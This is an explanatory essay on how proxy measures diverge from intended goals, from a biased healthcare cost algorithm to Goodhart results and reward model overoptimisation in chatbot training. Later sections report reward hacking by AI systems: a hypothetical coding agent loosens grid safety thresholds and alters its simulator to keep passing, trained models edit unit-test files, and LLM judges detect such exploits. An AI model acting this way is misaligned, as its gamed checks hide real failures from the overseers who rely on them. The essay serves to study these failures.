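The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested keeping the inputs and training process but predicting an index that combined health with cost. This change reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

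The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A condition enters the records only once someone has diagnosed it, so patients who see doctors less often may be sicker than the count shows. If so, the true gap is larger than the audit found. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that saving money was part of the programme's purpose, and to that extent cost is a defensible label.

### When there is nothing to compare with

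The audit worked because the hospital had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as bills. With only the scores and the bills, the researchers would have concluded that the algorithm treated both groups alike. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. That is true of a check against use of care, but comparing scores with illness separately by race is also a fairly ordinary check, and it exposed the problem. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) argues that the developer and the health system should have linked claims to clinical data and made this comparison before deployment. It adds that some inequalities appear only after deployment, because enrolment also depends on factors such as trust and language.

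Suppose a hospital keeps only billing records. Low spending in one district could mean that people there are healthy or that they can't get to a doctor. Both explanations fit the records equally well, and more bills wouldn't settle which is right. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend writing down how unobserved factors, such as access to care, might affect the recorded ones, and then checking how much the conclusions change under different assumptions. This gives a range of answers, which may be wide. Narrowing it would require measuring health directly, perhaps by examining a random sample of patients in each district.

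### What has changed since the audit

The day after the audit was published, New York regulators sent a letter asking the insurer UnitedHealth to prove that the algorithm wasn't racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. Government Technology identified the algorithm as Impact Pro. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer's team was working with the developer on the problem. Milliman (2020), which sells competing risk models, tested its own products for the same kind of bias.

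These responses show that vendors could run such checks and had reason to, but not what hospitals now use. The 84% reduction came from an experiment on the manufacturer's data, and it is unclear from public accounts which label the product later predicted. Researchers were still proposing pre-deployment checks of proxies in 2026, which suggests that the checks had not become routine.

### Outcomes seen only for people who were released

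The hospital had a recorded cost for every patient, but courts lack the relevant outcome for some defendants. US judges decide whether a defendant should await trial in jail based on what they predict the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether an algorithm could make this prediction better than judges do. The records show whether released defendants committed crimes, but not what jailed defendants would have done. This is the problem of *selective labels*, where an earlier decision determines which cases have a recorded outcome.

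Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge learns in court that 60 of them have steady jobs, which the files don't mention, and releases only those 60. Six of them commit a crime, so an algorithm trained on the records puts the risk for such files at 10%. If 20 of the 40 jailed defendants would have committed a crime if released, the true risk for the whole group is 26%. Testing the algorithm on other released defendants would not expose the error, because the same judge selected them in the same way.

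Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants, while a strict one releases 80, and 16 of those 80 commit crimes. The algorithm then picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, and the researchers count those ten as jailed. The outcomes for the remaining 80 are all on record, because the lenient judge released them. If only 12 of them committed crimes, the algorithm has done better than the strict judge while jailing the same number of people.

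This comparison doesn't require guesses about people in jail, but it covers only the choice of whom else to detain. An algorithm that replaced the judges' decisions entirely would also release some people whom even lenient judges had jailed, so its benefits depend partly on estimates of what those people would do. In one simulation of such a policy, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or the jailing rate fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

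The same gap affects other questions about bail. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, needed special methods to measure discrimination by bail algorithms because nobody sees the outcomes of jailed defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation and found that 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This weakens the assumption that judges usually know something useful that the files leave out, though a few may.

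### What else a judge might care about

Even with complete records, the algorithm could do better than judges on the outcome it predicts but worse on others that matter to them. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that judges may care especially about violent crime or racial inequity, while the algorithm predicts a single outcome. Economists call this the problem of *omitted payoffs*. For example, an algorithm might jail more shoplifters and release more people likely to commit assault. Total crime could then fall while assaults, which the judges most wanted to prevent, increased.

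To test for this, Kleinberg and colleagues looked at the omitted outcomes separately. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. This is good evidence that its advantage didn't come from neglecting these concerns. But the test covers only concerns that researchers have listed and have data on, so it can't rule out other harms.

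It may also be right to leave some omitted payoffs out. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation helps protect judges from blame if a defendant they release is later arrested for a violent offence. Judges' fear of blame affects their decisions and is missing from the label, but few people would want a developer to add it. Comparing an algorithm with the people it might replace shows where their aims differ, but somebody still has to decide which of those differences the target should include.

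### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies have plenty of labels because users generate them with every reply and click. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and spending at least two minutes on it. This assumes that users want to see the posts they are likely to engage with. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by asking users what they wanted. Using human ratings of chatbots involves a related assumption about what people's approval shows.

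In February 2023, 806 US Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. Researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The effects below are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied for the chronological feed.

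| Question | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards an opposing political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and for political tweets it was misleading. The ranking did work by Twitter's usual measure. Milli and colleagues note that company experiments had found that it made users spend more time on the platform.

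Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and political hostility than the engagement feed, and more happiness.

However, the hostility fell mainly because the feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. Almost all of the feed's reduction in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the other side. Readers got something closer to what they asked for, but they may have seen less disagreement as a result. If the target includes how well citizens understand their opponents, then stated preference is also a proxy, and it may fail in different ways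 from engagement.

This drawback may be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without any increase in material from the reader's own side. They also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half selected by the engagement algorithm, so few civil posts from opponents may have been available. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study provides no evidence about lasting effects on their views.

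In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at which kinds of engagement cause the trouble. They collected feeds from 715 US users of X in autumn 2024 and compared the users' stated values, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts the users followed matched their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. A repeat study found the same pattern for Democrats but a slight positive correlation for Republicans.

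The posts that users liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to did not. Among Democrats, the correlation between replies and values was slightly negative. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X's published code can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If this explanation is right, changing the weights would improve the feed without surveying users. The researchers have not tested it causally, and their data on individual engagement covered only 149 people.

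### Why good predictions can miss the hidden quantity

Need and what a reader values are both hidden causes of something that people record. Statisticians call such a quantity a *latent variable*, meaning one that appears in a model but not in the data. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Jacob Steinhardt explains why a model that predicts the recorded outcome well can still be wrong about the latent variable behind it. Write x for the inputs, y for the recorded outcome and z for the hidden quantity. The model's prediction is

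p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | z, x)

The sum runs over every possible value of z. Training compares only the left side with the data, so an error in one factor on the right can cancel an error in the other.

Steinhardt's example is a model of which drinks people buy, where z is how much each customer values each drink. Customers prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. Suppose that half the days are warm, and that 80% of customers buy cold drinks on warm days and 20% on cool ones. Without the temperature, the best prediction is that 50% will buy cold drinks every day, which is right on average. Someone who inferred preferences from this model would conclude that customers hardly care which drink they get, although on any given day most of them care a good deal.

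The model could also go wrong by using advertising as a substitute for temperature. If the shop happened to advertise on warm days, the model would predict sales better by attributing the demand to the advertisements. Its predictions would remain good until the shop advertised on a cold day in January. Steinhardt points out that a variable called "the utility function" is not necessarily one.

He attributes these failures mainly to misspecification and notes that a model of the right form would recover the hidden quantity given enough data and some technical conditions. The data have to be varied as well as plentiful. The epidemic model of D'Amour and colleagues, for example, had the right form, but early case counts could not separate the possible explanations.

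Steinhardt therefore proposes a stricter test than accuracy on familiar cases. An estimate of a latent variable is good if it supports accurate predictions across many different situations, including ones that someone has deliberately changed. Passing this test doesn't guarantee the estimate is true, but any error that would show up in one of those situations counts against it. Steinhardt admits it's less clear how to train a model to pass this test, since most of the changed situations haven't happened.

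Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those with Black doctors took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care. The assignment changed how much care patients used, but not how ill they were when they arrived. A model that estimated need from the use of care would have counted the difference between doctors as a difference in the patients' health.

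## When does optimising an incomplete measure make things worse?

The hospital's algorithm ranked patients by a poor proxy for need, but nobody was trying to raise that proxy, for instance by running up bills to move up the list. When a person or a machine does try to raise a measure, they may divert effort from things the measure leaves out. People who worry about unmeasured nuances assume that, with hard enough optimisation, this does more harm than good. Economists and computer scientists have worked out conditions under which that is true, and others under which it isn't.

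### Paying for some tasks and not others

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of whatever the tests covered. The usual models of incentive pay included only one task, so they couldn't represent teachers neglecting one task for another.

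In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides time among several tasks, and the personal cost depends on the total, C(t₁ + t₂ + …), so more time on one task makes time on the others more costly. The employer can measure only some of the tasks, and pays a fixed amount plus a bonus proportional to the measurement. Even without a bonus, the worker will do some work, because it brings some pleasure, and is willing to divide that work as the employer prefers.

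Suppose a building contractor will work eight hours a day for a fixed wage. The value of a day's work to the homeowner is the hours spent on speed multiplied by the hours spent on care, so an even split is worth 4 × 4 = 16. If the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing early, the contractor may work ten hours but spend them all on speed, and the day is worth 10 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract of this kind pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the contractor doesn't mind risk.

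The result depends on the tasks competing for attention. When they don't compete so directly, some bonus can be worthwhile. For a worker who doesn't mind risk and puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus on the measured task is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more work on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much harder further work on one task becomes as the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder further work on the unmeasured task becomes as the worker does more of it. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5, half of what the measured work is worth. If drilling basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, the ratio is negative and the best bonus is larger than the measured work alone would justify.

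*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this model to trained AI systems. A system divides limited effort among many aspects of quality, only some of which its developer can score. Its behaviour reflects partly the score and partly what the developer really wants. Wang and Huang prove that, under these assumptions, the system never puts more effort into an unscored aspect than would be ideal, and typically puts in less.

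For example, suppose a developer values accuracy and candour about doubts equally but scores only accuracy, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. If the score and the developer's real wishes have equal influence, accuracy has twice the weight of candour and gets 80% of the effort. Combined quality is then about 5% lower than with an even split.

That comparison is with the best use of the same effort, though, not with the system before training. If training also made the system four times as productive, candour would rise from 0.71 to 0.89 in this example, even with a smaller share of the effort. In this model it is hard to avoid falling short of the ideal, but training doesn't have to make things worse than they were before.

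Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI systems use more tools, because developers have to check how tools work together as well as how each works alone. Ten tools form 45 pairs, so there are up to 55 things to check. A hundred tools bring that to as many as 5,050. A developer who can do five checks per tool would cover about 91% of them with ten tools and about 10% with a hundred. These percentages treat every pair as equally important, though many may hardly matter in practice.

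### Four attributes and a limited budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model designed for AI from the outset. It describes the state of the world, s, by a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. A utility function U(s), which represents the whole target, gives the overall value of a state and increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if cost(s) ≤ 0, where the cost also increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. An AI system receives a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest, and it changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

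Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every unmeasured attribute (they call these "unmentioned") ends at its floor. To see why, suppose the process settled while the diversity of a news feed, which the proxy ignores, was still above its floor. The system could lower diversity a little and use the freed resources to improve an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would go up, so the process had not reached the proxy's highest value after all. The same argument applies to any unmeasured attribute that is still above its floor.

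The proof applies even if the system has no objective of reducing diversity, but it requires diversity to use resources that the measured attributes could use instead. If diversity used no resources, or helped to produce the things in the proxy, lowering it would not free any resources for them. The contractor's case depends on the same kind of competition.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). The overall value is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so A² + B² + C² + D² can be at most 100. We also assume that none of the four can go below zero.

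The best possible state has 5 each of revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being, for a total of 20. Diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use revenue plus engagement quality as the proxy. The system ends with about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement quality and no diversity or well-being, for a total of about 14.14.

Whether that is a loss depends on the starting point. The total falls from 18 to 14.14 if the four attributes start at (3, 3, 6, 6), but rises from 10 to 14.14 if they start at (1, 1, 4, 4). The next table traces the first case, assuming the system uses up spare resources first and then takes equally from diversity and well-being without wasting anything.

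| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy (A + B) | Overall total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The total improves at first, because the starting point left some resources unused and had less revenue and engagement quality than the ideal mix. It drops below 18 once revenue and engagement quality pass about 6.68 each. The final 1% increase in the proxy, from 14 to 14.14, lowers the total by nearly 2 points.

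### How low is the floor?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem concerns how far optimising a proxy can lower overall value. It considers the set of states that resources allow, ignoring the floors, and that are worth at least some amount *u*. If this set is *compact* for every *u*, meaning that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction, then optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings the overall value below any chosen level, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. They also prove the converse. Compactness roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to produce compactness, since people get less value from spending further resources on an attribute when they already have more of it.

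The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. The overall value is *x* + *y*, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. If beauty can't go below zero, the optimised state has about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the floor is −10 instead, happiness rises to about 4.32 and the overall value falls to about −5.68. Beauty drops by ten units for a gain of 0.07 units of happiness, because the proxy doesn't include beauty.

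Neth has two objections to explaining harm by compactness. One is that the theorem covers only cases where the floor is low enough, and real floors may not be. In the first version of the example, if people start with 2 of each, a total of 4, optimising happiness leaves them slightly better off, at 4.25. The floor prevents a net loss, as it does in the recommender that starts at (1, 1, 4, 4).

His other objection is that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value. If no state can be worth less than zero, then every state that resources allow is worth at least zero. The set of these states is unbounded, and so not compact, because an attribute can keep falling without breaking the resource limit. But proxies can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all states in the same order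 but always lies between 0 and 1. Optimising happiness still leads to the same lopsided state, although compactness now fails.

This seems to me the more serious objection.

 A condition that changes with the numbers attached to the states, while their order stays the same, can't be what makes optimisation harmful.

### Two tests of balance

Having an attribute at its floor is also not always bad. In Neth's example, the resource limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, the overall value is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. Each unit of resources does twice as much good when spent on *y* as on *x*, so the best state has *x* at its floor, and optimising the proxy reaches that state. Whether optimising a proxy makes things worse depends on how much people lose when the unmeasured attributes hit their floors. Neth proposes two conditions that address this loss directly.

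*Minimal Balance* holds if, in every possible state with the highest overall value, at least one unmeasured attribute is above its floor. Optimising the proxy then can't reach the highest value, because it sends every unmeasured attribute to its floor. The recommender satisfies this condition, because its best state has 5 of everything. Optimising A + B falls short of that state by 20 − 14.14 = 5.86, whatever the starting point. But someone starting at a total of 10 might accept this shortfall, since their total still rises to 14.14.

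*Actual Balance* holds if some unmeasured attribute starts above its floor and the starting state is better than every possible state in which that attribute is at its floor. Optimising the proxy must then leave things worse than they were at the start. In the recommender, the best state with no well-being has about 5.77 of each of the other three attributes and is worth about 17.32. Actual Balance therefore holds for the start at (3, 3, 6, 6), which is worth 18, but not for the start at (1, 1, 4, 4), which is worth 10.

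Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. A start at (2, 2, 6, 6) is worth 16, which is less than 17.32, yet optimising A + B still lowers the total to 14.14. Optimising a proxy that also included diversity would raise the total to 17.32. From a start worth 18, optimising any proxy that omits at least one of the four attributes lowers the total, regardless of how the proxy weights the others. Actual Balance is therefore useful when we know what a system's proxy omits but not exactly what the system is optimising.

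It also needs much less precise information about values than compactness does. People only have to judge that the starting point is better than any state without the attribute, not how much better it is. Neth finds the condition plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. For example, a university department whose papers have some significance would do worse research if significance fell to the minimum, however many papers it published.

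How often the condition holds depends partly on how many resources are unused at the start and whether the optimiser can add more. The start at (1, 1, 4, 4) uses only 34 of the 100 units of resources, so the optimiser can gain a lot before it has to sacrifice anything. New resources have a similar effect. If the optimiser doubled the budget to 200, it would end with 10 each of revenue and engagement quality, and the total of 20 would beat even the start with a total of 18.

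It also matters whether more of one good can make up for the loss of another. Adding the four attributes together assumes that it can. If the overall value were their product, a community with no well-being would be worth nothing, whatever its revenue. Actual Balance would then hold from any start with all four attributes above zero, and a larger budget wouldn't help. In the contractor's work, too, more of one good can't make up for the loss of another, which is why a bonus for speed does so much damage there. For a real AI system, much of the disagreement about harm is over which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

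All of these results describe where optimisation ends if it continues until the proxy can go no higher, but not how long that takes or what happens on the way. The recommender starts at 18 and improves people's lives until it reaches a total of 20, so a designer who stopped it there, or changed the proxy, would have done well. Neth accepts that using a proxy can improve things in the short run, and says that any result about the short run would need further assumptions about the path. So the theorems don't show that a system which has improved on some measure has already done harm.

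### Complete measures with mistakes in them

A measure can also take everything into account and still contain errors. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can set two railway switches in four ways. People rate three of these settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. The system's copy of the ratings is right about the first three but rates the crash at 1, so the system will choose the crash because it has the highest rating.

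Cross and colleagues prove a result for any finite set of states in which people don't rate all states the same and rate none as perfect. Any test that accepts a copy of these ratings with even one error can also accept a *catastrophic* copy, meaning one for which unlimited optimisation leads to the state people rate worst. Twenty two-way switches have just over a million settings, so to rule out catastrophic copies, the test would have to reject a copy with a single error in a million ratings.

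A catastrophic copy needs more errors if people would be equally happy with many different states. If they rate 100 out of 1,000 states as perfect, and use at least three different ratings overall, the copy needs at least 101 errors, because it has to underrate every perfect state and overrate a terrible one. In both cases, the theorem shows only that a catastrophic copy could pass the test. How likely training is to produce one depends on where the errors fall and how large they are.

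Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the size of the errors. They write the score of an answer as

U = V + X

where V is its true quality and X is the error. One way to optimise is to keep only answers that score above some threshold and then raise the threshold. This favours answers with high quality, but it also favours answers with lucky errors. What happens to average quality depends on which of the two is more likely to produce an extreme score.

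Suppose a score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread. On average, each then contributes half of the score, so answers that score 6 have an average quality of 3, and answers that score 10 have an average quality of 5. These scores overstate quality, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average.

Now suppose that a fault in the scoring adds 100 points to one answer in a thousand, regardless of quality. Nearly all the answers that score above 50 do so because of the fault. Selecting them raises the average score enormously, but their average quality is the same as that of answers picked at random.

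The second example is a crude version of a *heavy-tailed* error, one whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns average quality to its level without selection. If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit. They call the first result "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name overstates the result, which is that optimisation achieves nothing, not that it leads to disaster.

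These results are relevant to how companies train chatbots. Developers often train a chatbot to score highly on a *reward model*, which is itself trained on human judgements. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in the hope that this will prevent training from exploiting the reward model's worst errors.

Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty is unreliable if errors have heavy tails. Suppose the original chatbot gives a certain worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at a million. If training makes the answer a hundred times more common, the amount it adds to the average reward rises from 1 to 100. The answer still appears only once in 10,000 times, so the divergence is only about 0.0004. The average reward is much higher, but users get almost exactly the same chatbot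 as before.

To see whether real reward models behave like this, Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available ones on 30,000 random strings of text, and one of them on 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A chatbot that used the best one 1% of the time would incur a penalty of more than 13 units of divergence and gain less than 0.03 in reward. This is reassuring about those two models, but both are small by current standards, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings.

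Light tails are also not enough if the errors depend on quality, which Kwa and colleagues think they probably do in practice. If the score is exactly right for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones, with errors twice as spread out as quality itself, the highest scores will come mostly from mediocre answers with large errors. The usual check for bias wouldn't detect this, because the errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that some kind of dependence explains why quality has fallen under optimisation in experiments, even though reward models seem to have light tails.

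*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a more damaging kind of dependence, in which errors tend to be largest where there is least of what people want. Selecting for high scores then selects for large errors, and the amount of the true goal achieved falls towards zero. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where optimising becomes useless, from a strong form, where it becomes harmful. Noise alone, if it is independent of quality, produces at worst the weak form. The strong form requires some connection between scoring well and being bad, which competition for resources can create.

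### When does it become a catastrophe?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) has the most ambitious result of this kind. It concerns objectives that reward a system for outcomes, however it brings them about. In the paper's example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The grid now does well on both measures but is at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

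Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe as a failure that requires competence. They compare two systems. The first acts without any information about the world or about what people want, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. The second knows the world very well but pursues an arbitrary goal. In the situations they consider, the first is useless but harmless, while the second rearranges the world into something people would find nearly worthless. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the performance of these two systems.

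The theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain if a highly capable system is to stay above that threshold:

information ≥ (1 / *p*) × KL(*v*, *ε*)

Here *p* is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. The threshold is *v*, and *ε* is a number slightly above the average value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities *v* and *ε*. This divergence grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/*p* appears because any given good outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to identify many alternatives.

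Whether the minimum is out of reach depends on the numbers. If *v* is 0.5, *ε* is 0.01 and *p* is one in a billion, it is about 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes. Developers routinely train on far more data than that, although not all of it concerns what people want. For the coding agent, however, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes.

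The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. The objective is fixed in advance, the system finds the best possible strategy for it, and what people want is independent of what the system can bring about. Most importantly, knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. A designer who marked a blackout in one town as bad would have told the system nothing about a blackout in the next town. Human preferences are much more regular than this, and a system that could learn the pattern might need far less information.

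Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and everything in a group has the same value. They argue that the amount of information needed could still be prohibitive, because a whole group of similar outcomes may be about as hard to bring about as any one of them. But knowing one group's value still gives no information about another's, and they leave other forms of generalisation to future work. The theorem is therefore better evidence about objectives that list good and bad outcomes one by one than about objectives learned from examples with a common pattern.

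They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose some strategies look equally good without any information about preferences, but some are in fact better than others. Then even with a small amount of information, there is an objective containing no more than that amount, and a limited degree of optimisation, for which the system does better on average than it would with no information. As in the recommender example, moderate optimisation for a flawed objective can help even where unlimited optimisation would be disastrous. The theorem doesn't identify the right amount of optimisation in a particular case, and it doesn't cover how systems behave after training, when they may no longer be optimising the objective explicitly.

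## What do human ratings and automatic checks leave out of training?

The theory of incomplete proxies takes the proxy as given, but companies that train chatbots have to build one from human raters' choices or from automatic checks such as software tests. Each step of building it can leave out different parts of the target.

### From a rater's choice to a reward

OpenAI would like to optimise for qualities such as the helpfulness of a response, but judging these requires people to check carefully, so it uses a reward model as a proxy.

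Suppose a skier asks a chatbot whether a slope is safe today. The chatbot writes two answers. Answer A is a confident yes. Answer B explains that safety depends on buried layers of snow and recommends the local avalanche bulletin. A rater picks the better answer, and the company records the choice. After collecting many such comparisons, it trains the reward model, a network that takes a question and an answer and returns a number *r*. The usual assumption is that

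P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 raters chose the confident yes, the best fit gives that answer a reward about 1 point higher than the other's. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simpler method, best-of-*n* sampling, leaves the chatbot unchanged, generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

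A rater's choice between two answers may not reflect whether the slope is safe. Raters told to pick the clearer answer have no reason to consider safety. Raters told to judge accuracy may not notice that answer A ignores the buried layers, and those who do notice still can't check the snow from a desk. More raters with the same instructions and knowledge would tend to miss the same things. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention a robotic hand that was trained with human feedback and learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

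The recorded choice also leaves out the rater's reasons. If the longer answers in the comparisons were usually better, a reward model can fit the choices by rewarding length. That works until the chatbot writes answers much longer than any the raters saw.

### Tests in place of raters

For code, developers can replace raters with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check for the expected results. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Tests are cheap and consistent, and a confident tone doesn't affect their results.

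Automatic checks miss whatever nobody wrote a test for. Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts patients by age, and the tests use three short lists. A program that sorts correctly gets a reward of 1, but so does one that just stores the three answers, or one that would take hours on the hospital's full list. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a test suite checks only a subset of a program's specification. The specification may also leave out things the hospital wanted, and human maintainers reject some code that passes every test.

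A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to change the tests if it has access to them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained on coding tasks with rewards for passing unit tests. Both models learned to edit the test files.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, use a dataset with 3,632 runs in which a coding agent earned its reward through an exploit. They attribute such failures to the gap between what a person specified and what that person meant. The dataset shows that many automatic checks will reward the wrong thing, but not how often agents exploit them unprompted, because the agents' instructions had encouraged them to cheat.

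A second check can catch some of this. In the same dataset, language models acting as judges caught 62% of the exploits when they could read the agent's reasoning but not the instruction to cheat. They caught 44% when they could see only its commands and the results. At both rates, the judges wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate runs.

### The score that rises and then falls

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of the answers, which is expensive to get from people. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, set a tenth aside for testing, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each of the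 smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original language model. The constant α sets how steeply the score rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5 and is back to zero when *d* is 5. The divergence for best-of-*n* is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the peak corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, the curve was *d*(α − β log *d*). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for *n* up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

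Larger reward models had a smaller β. In the example, halving β would double both the height of the peak and the distance at which it occurs. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

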